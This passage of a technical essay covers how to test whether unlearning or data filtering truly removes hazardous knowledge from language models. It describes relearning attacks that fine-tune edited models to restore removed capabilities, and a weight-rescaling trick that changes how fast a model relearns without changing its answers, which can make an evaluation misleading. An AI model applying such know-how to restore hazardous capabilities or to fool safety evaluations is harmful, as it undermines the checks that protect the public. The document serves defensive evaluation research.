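They edited Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The edits used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a model could not pass by losing only one format. For the main results, they used edits that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They then retrained for six epochs at each of six learning rates and kept the best score on V, averaged over two choices of V. They report

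$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{edited model's accuracy on V after retraining on T}}{\text{original model's accuracy on V after retraining on T}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates in Years.

The recovery rate doesn't account for guessing. If the original model scored 66% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the edited model scored 58%. Guessing alone would be expected to score 25%, and above that level the edited model would have 33 of the original's 41 points, or 80%. Choosing the learning rate by the score on V also slightly inflates that score, though the original model's score is inflated too if it goes through the same search. With two sets of 157 questions, chance alone can move a score by about 5 points.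 None of this changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge had survived.

To check that the test can find hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger hid some on purpose. They taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some people's birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy was 35% on the suppressed birthdays and 82% on the rest. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test also found hidden knowledge after RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning difficult, once they had searched widely enough for a good learning rate and number of epochs.

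The test can fail. If an edit hid each fact in a separate part of the network, undoing the suppression of T might not improve performance on V. Some capabilities also don't divide into independent facts. Any set of programming exercises, for example, teaches skills that help with other exercises, so a rise on V could be new learning.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) later used the same approach to test a method called JensUn, retraining the edited model on two of five forgotten topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. In another run, retraining on up to ten of 20 forgotten questions about one topic brought back at most one of the remaining answers. These results are much better than Deeb and Roger's, but the five-topic test is open to the objection about separate hiding places. The single-topic run is more convincing on that point.

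A rise in accuracy after retraining is hard to interpret when two edited models start from different levels. For this reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares saved copies that have nearly equal accuracy before retraining, and measures their accuracy on the held-out facts afterwards.

### Why knowledge added by fine-tuning behaves differently

On the random birthdays, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same kind of retraining. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a 35% recovery rate would put the edited model only a few points above that, so these two methods may have removed nearly all of its knowledge of the birthdays.

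Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Chew and colleagues give a simple argument for this. If a model learned something in a recent round of fine-tuning, restoring the weights from before that round removes it without affecting older knowledge. For knowledge from pretraining, no such earlier model exists, and Chew and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, forgetting always makes the model lose some other knowledge too.

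Their experiments fit the argument. They compared real faces and landmarks, which two image-and-text models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. When they applied NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply within the first epoch, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. *PULSE* (2025) found a similar contrast in the damage to an image-and-text model's general ability, which fell by at most about 10% after unlearning fine-tuned knowledge and by more than 90% after unlearning knowledge from pretraining.

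Tests on invented facts can therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is. This applies to TOFU, which uses biographies of invented authors that a model must first learn by fine-tuning. The results with deliberately hidden birthdays show that fine-tuned knowledge can also survive an edit, so it differs from pretrained knowledge only in degree.

The birthday result also shows how fragile such tests are. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining brought the information back. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the conclusion reversed for two of the three methods.

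### Giving a reference model the same training

Where independent facts are unavailable, the evaluator can measure new learning directly. A reference model, which never trained on the target material, gets exactly the same fine-tuning as the edited model. Whatever it gains, it must have learned or worked out during that fine-tuning. The original model gets the training too, to show how high the score can go. The share of the remaining gap that the edited model closes is its excess recovery:

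$$\text{excess recovery} = \frac{\text{edited after} - \text{reference after}}{\text{original after} - \text{reference after}}$$

Suppose that after the fine-tuning the edited model scores 58%, the reference model 45% and the original model 66%. Excess recovery is then

$$\frac{58 - 45}{66 - 45} = \frac{13}{21} \approx 0.62.$$

A value of 0 means the edited model did no better than the reference model, which had never seen the material, and a value of 1 means it did as well as the original. The recovery rate for the same scores is 58/66, or 88%. If the original and edited models had scored 65% and 27% before the fine-tuning, the recovered share would be 31/38, or 82%. Both the recovery rate and the recovered share include points that the reference model also gained.

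That correction can be large. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applied relearning attacks to classifiers, including some retrained from scratch without one of their classes. Before the attack, the retrained models recognised none of the test examples from the missing class. After an existing attack called PRA, they recognised 70% on average over ten choices of class. Models that had unlearned the class by ordinary fine-tuning reached 59%. Someone who saw only the 59% would have concluded that the knowledge was hidden, even though models that had never learned the class did better.

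The result can also be the opposite, as it was for the image classifiers whose reference model stayed at about 50% accuracy. *UNO* (2025) found both patterns in models that generate images. After 50 updates on handwritten digits, every edited model produced the forgotten class less often than the retrained reference did, but on photographs of faces, every edited model regained more than the reference. A result on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict the result on another.

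For language models, *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained edited models on a random tenth of the forget set and measured how much of an answer's beginning a model needed to produce the rest. The reference model, trained only on the retain set, remained poor at this throughout, so most of what the edited models regained can't have come from the retraining data. Models edited with an improved version of NPO stayed close to the reference, while those edited with RMU using ordinary updates rebounded sharply.

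The imitation experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the fine-tuning is necessary. They trained a model that had learned English and Korean to imitate a reference model that had learned only English, until their outputs were almost identical. An immediate test could hardly have distinguished them, but when both were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator learned much faster at every learning rate. A third model, which imitated the same reference from random weights, learned Korean at about the reference's pace, so imitation by itself was not the cause.

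### Deleted facts that can be worked out again

A reference model sometimes recovers forgotten facts without being taught them. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi studied this in knowledge-graph embeddings in *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026). A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as "Paris, capital of, France". An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, and uses these lists to rank possible completions of a link. Because many facts in a graph imply others, a model can infer a deleted fact from those that remain.

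Fazel and colleagues deleted 10% of the facts in a graph called FB15k-237 and trained a reference model from scratch without them. Next they gave the edited and reference models identical further training on retained facts and some new ones, with none of the deleted facts among them. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for one ranked second and so on. What they call leakage is the edited model's gain on the deleted facts minus the reference model's gain. With one standard type of embedding, they found:

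| Unlearning method | Gain of the edited model | Gain of the reference model | Leakage | Leakage as a share of the erased knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroFisher | 0.093 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 129% |
| GraphDPO | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 76% |
| KAU, their own method | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.022 | 37% |

The reference gains differ because the researchers judged each method at the training settings and epoch where it leaked most. Inference from the remaining facts could account for about two-thirds of KAU's gain and 44% of GraphDPO's, but the rest of GraphDPO's gain is still large. GraphDPO's edit also increased errors on true facts about the same entities. Repairing those errors moved the entities' numbers back towards their earlier values, and the deleted facts returned too.

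Leakage compares gains, while excess recovery compares final scores, so the two can give different results. Suppose a heavy edit leaves a model scoring 15% where the reference scores 27%, and both then reach 45%. The edited model gained 12 points more than the reference, so it shows leakage, but its excess recovery is zero. Evaluators should also report the starting scores so that readers can see when a larger gain reflects only a lower starting point.

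A reference model comes from one random training run. When Fazel and colleagues trained two more, KAU's estimated leakage ranged from 0.016 to 0.025, though the ranking of the methods didn't change. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports the same kind of noise in small language models. The probabilities that two retrained references gave to a fact could easily differ by a factor of two and a half in the typical model family, and by a factor of more than 18 in the noisiest.

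Excess recovery is also unreliable when the reference model scores almost as high as the original, because the denominator is then close to zero. In the invented example, a three-point error in the edited model's score would change excess recovery by 0.14. If the reference had reached 60%, the same error would change it by 0.5. The evaluator should compare the models at several checkpoints and rely on those where the reference still scores well below the original.

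### When no reference model exists

Most developers can't afford to train a large model twice. For them, the best option for factual knowledge is the split into T and V, which needs no reference model as long as the facts in T don't help a model infer those in V. The evaluator can check this on any model that already does badly on V, such as an older or smaller one. If training on T raises that model's score on V well above guessing, the facts are not independent enough.

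Another option is to add control facts that the model can't know. Yang and Yeung taught small models two sets of invented facts and then unlearned one set. For each forgotten fact they calculated

$$\Delta = \text{loss of the edited model} - \text{loss of the base model},$$

where the base model is the one from before the teaching. They calculated the same difference for invented facts of the same kind that no model had ever seen, and tested whether the forgotten facts had lower values. In 45 combinations of model and random seed, this test flagged the model that still knew everything every time, and it cleared the retrained reference 44 times.

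Control facts are cheap, and a test needs plenty of them. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ controls, the smallest probability value that Yang and Yeung's rank test can produce is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

With four of each, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Someone testing 20 edited models while keeping the total error rate at 5% would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reject even one of them, so no model could fail, however much it had retained. With 16 controls, the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/4,845, which is low enough.

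The method fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts. On TOFU, even the reference model retrained without the forgotten authors predicted facts about them far better than unrelated new facts, and the test rejected every edited model. The method can also pass a model that still has the knowledge. Yang and Yeung lowered the raw scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount and left the knowledge intact. In 12 of the 45 cases, the edited model passed all their tests that involved no retraining. Training would have exposed the edit, since they note that such a model relearns instantly.

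Control facts are therefore most useful alongside fine-tuning. If the score on V rises by 25 points and the score on control questions in the same format rises by five, practice with the format explains little of the gain. If the knowledge came from pretraining, there is no base model to compare with, but an evaluator can still write controls about invented people or about events after the training data end. True facts may be easier to guess than invented ones, so the evaluator should also measure the score on each kind before fine-tuning.

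A filtered model that someone else has published is a weaker substitute. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, but these are useful mainly as references for each other. If the edited model differs from the filtered one in size or training data, it may learn biology faster or slower for reasons unrelated to the edit.

### Speed as evidence

Before these methods, researchers often judged an edit by how quickly the lost ability came back. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, defines relearn time as the number of epochs an edited model needs to regain its original accuracy on the forget set. A short relearn time suggests that the model kept the information. A later variant, the Anamnesis Index, allows a margin around the original accuracy. Deeb and Roger object that relearn time has no reliable baseline. If the score returns after 40 steps, we can't tell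 whether that is fast without knowing how long it would take to learn the information for the first time.

A more precise version of the idea is the hitting time, the number of updates a specified attack needs to bring the loss on the target material down to a chosen level:

$$\tau = \min\{\,t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ denotes the weights after $t$ updates, $L$ is the loss, averaged over any randomness in the attack, and $\epsilon$ is the chosen level. For a given model, the hitting time depends on the attack, including its optimiser, learning rate and choice of trainable weights.

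Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, asked whether removing all the information guarantees a long hitting time. A model with a single weight shows that it doesn't. The input $X$ is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is always the same as the input. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. It then outputs 0 for every input, so its output has no mutual information with the answer. The loss is

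$$L(a) = \tfrac12 (aX - X)^2 = \tfrac12 (a-1)^2,$$

because $X^2 = 1$. At $a = 0$ the slope is −1, so one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is perfect. It had nothing hidden to recover. The task was just very easy to learn.

Fast recovery can happen without stored information, and another of their examples shows that stored information need not speed up recovery. A model with one weight, starting at zero, trains once on a harmful example whose label is +1 or −1 and then on many harmless examples whose label is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the harmful example moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1, and 50 harmless ones shrink it to about 0.0005 in size. The weight's sign still matches the harmful label, so all the information remains. But fine-tuning on the harmful example starts from almost the same loss as in a model that never trained on it, and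 takes about as long.

### Changing the speed without changing the model's answers

Rosati and colleagues also changed how fast real models relearn without altering anything the models could do. An attention head multiplies a list of numbers from one token, the query, by a list from another, the key. If someone multiplies all the weights that produce queries by $\alpha$ and divides all those that produce keys by $\alpha$, the product stays the same:

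$$(\alpha q)\cdot(k/\alpha) = q \cdot k$$

The model's outputs are identical, apart from rounding, but it trains differently. The gradient on the enlarged query weights is $1/\alpha$ of what it was, and a step of a given size changes a weight that is $\alpha$ times larger by $1/\alpha$ as much in relative terms. In terms of the original weights, each query update is therefore $\alpha^2$ times smaller and each key update $\alpha^2$ times larger, which is a factor of 64 when $\alpha = 8$.

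They applied this to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and to one of the filtered ones. They trained every weight on 1,173 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, using plain gradient descent on small batches, and kept the other 100 questions for testing. Each run made 293 updates, and they ran each setting with three random seeds:

| Model | $\alpha$ | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
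|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered model and finished with a lower score. Rescaling the filtered model let it match the unfiltered one on the training questions, while rescaling the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the unscaled filtered one. The same model can evidently look more or less resistant to training depending on how its weights are scaled.

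Rosati and colleagues' runs don't fully support their claim that O'Brien and colleagues' results on resistance are "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model. They compare a filtered model at a favourable setting with an unfiltered model at its ordinary one. An attacker could rescale either model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each, but they report no setting meant to speed up the unfiltered model. Even so, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind on the held-out questions.

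The runs are also small. A score on 100 questions can be off by nearly ten points in either direction. All three seeds used the same 100 questions and varied only the order of the training questions. The comparison used only one learning rate and one optimiser. Many people fine-tune with optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight and may respond differently to rescaling.

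The training data makes it hard to interpret the scores as knowledge. Training on more than a thousand questions in the test's format could well teach a model to pick the longest answer, a strategy that alone earns 46% on the full set. The unscaled filtered model finished at 45.3%, so some of what these runs measured may be a test-taking habit learned during the attack.

A smaller experiment shows how the same rescaling could mislead someone who relies on a reference model. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell world news from business news, and then scrubbed that ability. The scrubbed models needed 252 updates on average to regain it, while models that had never learned the task needed 75, so the scrubbing seemed to have worked. But rescaling one scrubbed model reduced the number of updates it needed from 280 to 25 without changing its answers. The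 comparison is limited because only one model was rescaled and the untaught models were far worse at the other news categories, but it still shows that an evaluator can't rely on a single hitting time.

### The case for filtering

O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering has a tenfold advantage. They base this on much longer attacks, so a reversal over 293 updates on test questions doesn't overturn it. The experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Lee and colleagues also favour filtering. Both teams tried several learning rates, which allows for some differences in learning speed.

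None of these experiments tried rescaling, though, and an attacker could do it in one pass over the weights with no extra data. The size of filtering's advantage is therefore less certain than it appears from the published figures. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering and unlearning may slow an attacker, but that removing information can't guarantee a slowdown by itself. To settle this, someone would have to run long attacks on filtered and unfiltered models, search over learning rates and rescalings for both, and compare the best result for each.

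### What fast and slow recovery can prove

If a capability returns quickly after training on the target material, the removal gives little protection against people who have that material, whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned it anew. To show that the knowledge was hidden, the evaluator needs a comparable reference model that learns much more slowly even at its best settings. The return of facts in V after training on T is even stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on speed.

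Slow recovery is weaker evidence than fast recovery, because it shows only that the attacks the evaluator tried were slow on the weights as released. The information may still be there, and a faster attack may exist. The evaluator should be especially suspicious if the edited model learns more slowly than a reference model. Lacking the knowledge would only make it as slow as the reference, so something else must be slowing it down, such as general damage, badly scaled weights or a defence against fine-tuning. The evaluator should try higher learning rates, another optimiser and a few rescalings on both models before attributing the difference to the edit.

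## A schedule of tests, with a worked example

An evaluator should run the three tests from least to most demanding, starting with the immediate test and ending with adaptation, and stop as soon as the model fails one required for its release. Many of the edits described so far would have failed before adaptation, which usually takes the most computing and is the only stage that needs hazardous training data. The schedule begins before the edit, when the evaluator sets the passing thresholds, because people who set a threshold after seeing the scores can easily choose one that the model passes.

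### What to write down before the edit

The plan should state:

- the claim, for example that customers will not restore the capability by accident
- the budget for each stage, in examples, updates, learning rates and random seeds
- the threshold that no score may exceed
- the side effects, meaning how much other ability the edit may cost

The threshold should depend on the harm the developer wants to prevent. One option is the score of a public model that experts have found to be of little use to an attacker. The score expected from random guessing is often too strict a threshold, because a model that was not trained on the subject may exceed it using general knowledge.

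Researchers have set different limits on side effects. Besides their 10-point limit for Python and Bash, Proud and Fram allowed the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05 (a rise of 0.05 makes a typical token about 5% less likely). When removing facts about film directors, they allowed a drop of less than 3 points on other directors. Deeb and Roger accepted edits that reduced accuracy on the retain set by up to 5% of its original value. A developer would do better to base its limits on what its users need, since a hospital, for example, may not tolerate a 5% loss in general biology.

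The people who edit the model should not choose the exact data for the later tests. Otherwise, they can tune an edit until it survives one set of texts and learn little about whether it would survive others. Fazel and colleagues applied this separation in their experiments on knowledge graphs by letting the unlearning method use information about the kind of facts that would arrive after release, but not the particular facts.

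### The pass rule

Proud and Fram write the standard as two inequalities:

$$\max_{a \in A(B),\; f \in F} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau, \qquad \Delta U(\theta; \theta_0) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta$ the edited one. $A(B)$ contains the training runs that fit in the budget $B$, and $F$ contains the question formats. $M_f$ is the score in format $f$, and "cast" converts the weights to the precision in which the developer will release them. The worst score over all allowed training runs and formats must not exceed the threshold $\tau$, and the loss of other abilities, $\Delta U$, must not exceed the limit $\epsilon$. If $A(B)$ includes a run with no updates, the rule covers the immediate test too. A pass applies only to the runs that the evaluator tried.

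The rule also needs room for sampling error. To claim that half of the Perl skill had gone, Proud and Fram required a measured loss of at least 56%. With a multiple-choice test of $n$ questions, the evaluator can instead require

$$s + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} \le \tau,$$

where $s$ is the worst score. A model whose true score is exactly at the threshold will then pass only about one time in 20.

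The plan should also say how much general ability an attacked copy must keep for its score to count.

### Running the tests

1. Test the original and reference models, then give them the same further training that the edited model will get. If the reference model crosses the threshold within the budget, removing the knowledge will not be enough to pass, and the developer learns this before paying for an edit.
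2. Test the edited model immediately, in its release precision and in several formats, with jailbreaks where customers could use them. Stop if it fails.
3. Give separate copies different kinds of benign fine-tuning. Stop if the release requires this test and any copy fails.
4. Give further copies adaptation, up to the full budget.

Every run should start from the same saved file. In the last two stages, the evaluator tests after the first update and then each time the number of updates doubles. An experiment by Proud and Fram shows why testing should start this early. They used two methods to train models to refuse, with three models per method, and first tested them after eight steps of hostile fine-tuning. By then all six had largely stopped refusing, so the test could not show whether refusals lasted longer with one method.

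Proud and Fram treat a failed attack as informative only when the same attack can undo a strong baseline edit. When their attacks on one group of models failed to recover half of what an RMU edit had removed, they didn't use those attacks to judge the method they were studying.

The main search for an effective attack on Perl covered five learning rates and four amounts of data, from 8 to 512 examples, with three seeds for each combination. Only 13 of the 20 combinations produced measurable recovery with every seed. The other seven were all four combinations at the highest learning rate and three of the four at the second highest. An evaluator who had tried only the highest rate might have concluded that the edit was durable.

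An edit can also look durable because it has damaged the model's ability to learn anything. To check for this, Proud and Fram tried to teach some edited models invented facts. The edited models passed on five of eight facts and the unedited model on six. Eight facts are too few to detect moderate damage, but the check takes little effort, and a version with more facts would be worth adding.

### Which tests each release needs

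| Release | Immediate test | Benign fine-tuning | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, no fine-tuning | Yes, with jailbreaks | No | Optional |
| Hosted, customers can fine-tune | Yes, with jailbreaks | Yes | Yes, within what the service allows |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the full budget |
| Developer will train the model further | Yes, before and after that training | Yes, including the planned training | Only if the final release requires it |

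For a hosted model, a short adaptation run is optional but useful, because Che and colleagues found that it usually revealed at least as much as the best jailbreak. The first row assumes that nobody steals the weights, so a developer who doubts its security should plan as if it were going to publish them.

When customers can fine-tune the model, the evaluator should fine-tune it through the same service, with its limits and data filters on. If the filter rejects the hazardous texts, the result is evidence about the filter. A second run with the filter off shows how much the edit to the model contributes.

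A developer who plans more training can avoid some of this work by finishing that training before making the edit. If that isn't possible, the developer should try the planned training on a copy of the model first.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters after removing its knowledge of hazardous biology. The evaluator has 1,273 four-option questions, screened so that the length or style of an answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct. The threshold is 40%. The adaptation budget is 10,000 documents and 8,192 updates, and the edit may lower the score on neighbouring biology by at most 4 points. The model scores below are invented, but the statistics are real.

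A model that guesses has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1273}} = 0.0121,$$

or about 1.2 points. The best of 20 independent readings lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which is $25 + 1.87 \times 1.21 = 27.3\%$. Someone who tests 20 such models and reports only the highest score will therefore seem to have found a little knowledge where there is none.

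Taking the best score across several learning rates inflates the result more when the test has fewer questions. With the 314 questions and six learning rates that Deeb and Roger used, a model that only guessed would average about 28% at its best rate, if its scores at the six rates were independent.

In the example, adaptation uses five learning rates, four amounts of data and three seeds, for 60 runs. With 14 checkpoints per run and three question formats, the evaluator gets 2,520 readings. To prevent the choice of a lucky reading from inflating the final score, the evaluator splits the questions at random into 637 for selection and 636 for confirmation. The evaluator uses the selection questions to find the checkpoint and format with the highest score, then reports that pair's score on the confirmation questions. If the model were guessing and the readings were independent, the highest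 score on the selection half would average about 31%, while the chosen checkpoint would average 25% on the other half. Readings from one model are correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller.

Splitting the questions raises the standard error at chance to 1.7 points, and the selection half may pick a checkpoint that isn't the worst. The evaluator therefore retests the five highest-scoring checkpoints on the other half and requires all of them to pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if one of the five is really at or above the threshold, that one alone has only about a 5% chance of passing.

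With 636 questions and a threshold of 40%, a checkpoint passes if its measured score is 36.8% or lower. A checkpoint with a true score of 35% would pass about five times in six. With only 157 questions, the highest passing score would be 33.8%, so a developer with a sound edit has good reason to use a larger test.

The evaluator gives each kind of training to all three models, and these are the highest confirmed scores:

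| Stage | Runs per model | Original model | Reference model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | None | 65.0% | 29.0% | 28.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 18 | 66.0% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| After adaptation | 60 | 67.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% |

In the immediate test, the edited model gets 178 of the 636 confirmation questions right, or 28.0%. The upper limit from the pass rule is 30.9%, so the model passes easily.

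The side effects are a closer call. On 1,000 questions about neighbouring biology, the original model gets 710 right and the edited model 685, a loss of 2.5 points. Because both models answered the same questions, only the changed answers affect the error. The edited model lost 45 questions and gained 20, which gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{65 - 25^2/1000}}{1000} = 0.008.$$

The standard error is 0.8 points and the upper limit on the loss is 3.8, just under the allowed 4. Someone who treated the two scores as unrelated samples would calculate a standard error of 2.1 points and an upper limit of 5.9, and wrongly fail the edit.

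The benign fine-tuning uses six kinds of data at three learning rates. The worst checkpoint scores 36.9% on the selection half and 34.6% on the confirmation half (220 questions). Its upper limit is 37.7%, so it passes, as do the next four. The control, a copy of the original model trained to refuse biology questions, rises from 27% to 61% after the same fine-tuning, so the training was strong enough to undo trained refusal. The edited model's recovered share is 18%, while the reference model gains only one point, which suggests that the edit left some knowledge behind.

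The adaptation test is decisive, and the model fails it. The worst-case checkpoint answers 331 confirmation questions correctly, or 52.0%, and the lower confidence limit of 48.8% is well above the threshold. The smallest successful run used 100 documents and 64 updates. The reference model reached at most 36%, so the excess recovery is $(52-36)/(67-36) = 0.52$.

The developer should not publish these weights. It could host the model without offering fine-tuning if the model also withstands jailbreaks. Letting customers fine-tune the model would be risky, because one determined customer could restore the capability with 100 suitable documents, unless the service reliably rejects them.

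### Wording for the conclusion

| Result | What the evaluator can write |
|---|---|
| Fails the immediate test | The edited model still has the capability, and showed it in this format. |
| Passes the immediate test, fails after benign fine-tuning | The model did not show the capability as released, but training on this harmless data restored it. |
| Fails only after adaptation, and the reference model stays far behind | Ordinary training did not restore the capability in our runs. Training on the subject did, at this cost, and the edit had left some of the knowledge in the weights. |
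| Fails only after adaptation, and the reference model does as well | A comparable model can learn the subject within this budget. Our test does not show that the edited model had kept it. |
| Passes every stage, and the control edit fails | No run within this budget brought the model above the threshold. |
| Passes every stage, but so does the control edit | The test was too weak to support a conclusion about later training. |
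| Passes every stage, but exceeds the side-effect limit | The low score may come from general damage, and the edit does not meet the standard. |

The invented model belongs in the third row. A suitable report would read: "The edited model scored 28% before further training and at most 35% after 18 benign fine-tuning runs. After training on 100 documents about the subject, it passed the 40% threshold within 64 updates." Even for a model in the fifth row, the word "removed" is justified only if the report also states the budget. If the developer wants to claim that the information is no longer in the weights, the evaluator can add the test in which the model is retrained on some facts and questioned about others.

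### When to test again

A developer who changes the weights can no longer rely on the old results. These changes call for a new test:

- further training of any kind, including the next unlearning request, or merging the model with another one
- a new numerical precision or quantization
- a wider release, such as opening fine-tuning to customers or publishing the weights
- new tools, more computing time per answer or new instructions to the model
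- a published attack that works better than those in the plan
- newly public training data on the subject
- an incident of misuse, or signs that test questions have leaked into training data

The evaluator rarely has to repeat every test. New tools don't change the weights, so a hosted model needs only a new immediate test. When a better fine-tuning attack appears, the evaluator needs to do another adaptation run on the same edited model. If the weights are already public, a new result can still inform the decision about the next release.

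### Cost, budgets and hazardous data

At about $100 each, the earlier estimate for O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack, 60 runs would cost about $6,000. Repeating them on the original and reference models would bring the total to about $18,000. This is small next to the cost of training a model from scratch, but for a model a hundred times larger than theirs, it could approach $2 million. If developers object to the cost, an evaluator can reduce it by running short attacks across the whole grid and extending only the most successful ones, at the risk of missing an attack that starts slowly.

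The evaluator can stop testing at a defined point, which answers a second objection, that testing never ends because an attacker can always train for longer. Once the reference model, which never saw the material, reaches the threshold, the evaluator can stop because a longer run would reveal little about whether the edit worked. If the reference model stays below the threshold, as in the example, the evaluator stops when the test has used the resources available to the attacker named in the plan.

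The objection about hazardous data is harder to answer. The order of the tests limits the use of such data, because a model that fails an earlier test never reaches the stage that needs it. The evaluator can also debug the attack on harmless stand-ins first. The remaining problem is security, since the 60 runs in the worked example, with 14 checkpoints each, would leave 840 copies of the edited model, some of them dangerous. The evaluator should score each copy as soon as the run produces it, delete all but the few needed for confirmation, and delete those afterwards. If that is still too risky, the developer can skip adaptation, but then it has no evidence to support publishing the weights.

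### What official guidance and company frameworks require

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) comes close to requiring the last stage. Companies that sign it commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks. The more their case for release depends on those safeguards, the more thoroughly they must test them. They must also draw out a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and the chapter suggests fine-tuning as one method. A signatory that relied on unlearning to justify publishing weights would therefore have to test whether an attack could restore the removed capability.

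Several of its other provisions fit the schedule. Signatories must leave a safety margin for tests that fail to draw out a capability and for safeguards that people get around. Large samples, repeated runs and keeping test data out of training count as signs of a valid evaluation. Evaluation teams should have enough time, and the provisions describe at least 20 business days as suitable for most methods. Signatories must keep a secure register of every place they store unreleased weights, which would presumably include those 840 copies.

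The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also requires a new assessment if a signatory deliberately changes a model, for instance by further training, and the change undermines its case for release. The signatory must finish this assessment before offering the changed version. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities haven't changed. But the appendix on evaluations doesn't set a budget for fine-tuning attacks or include a separate test for harmless training that restores a capability by accident.

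The European Commission describes the code as voluntary and this chapter as relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. The chapter is therefore unlikely to apply to a small company that publishes an edited 8-billion-parameter model. Outsiders who assess larger companies already look for fine-tuning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with the code's requirements for drawing out a model's abilities.

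OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a more direct commitment that evaluations should approximate what an adversary could extract, including by fine-tuning the model if the company will release the weights. Allowing customers to fine-tune a model, or publishing it, can also require a new assessment. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether malicious fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss-120b to OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

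The same framework has a gap that matters for edited models. OpenAI says in a footnote that if a model falls below the "High" level, versions fine-tuned or quantized from it will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is sensible for a model that never had the capability, but an edited model may be below "High" only because of the edit, which fine-tuning or quantization can undo. The developer should therefore treat the edit itself as a reason to test again. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company because the new version of the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

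Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, further training or the release of an updated model can lead to a new evaluation. The framework does not mention fine-tuning a model before testing it, but OpenAI describes it as complementary to the *Preparedness Framework*, so the omission doesn't cancel the earlier commitment. That commitment may still change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*.
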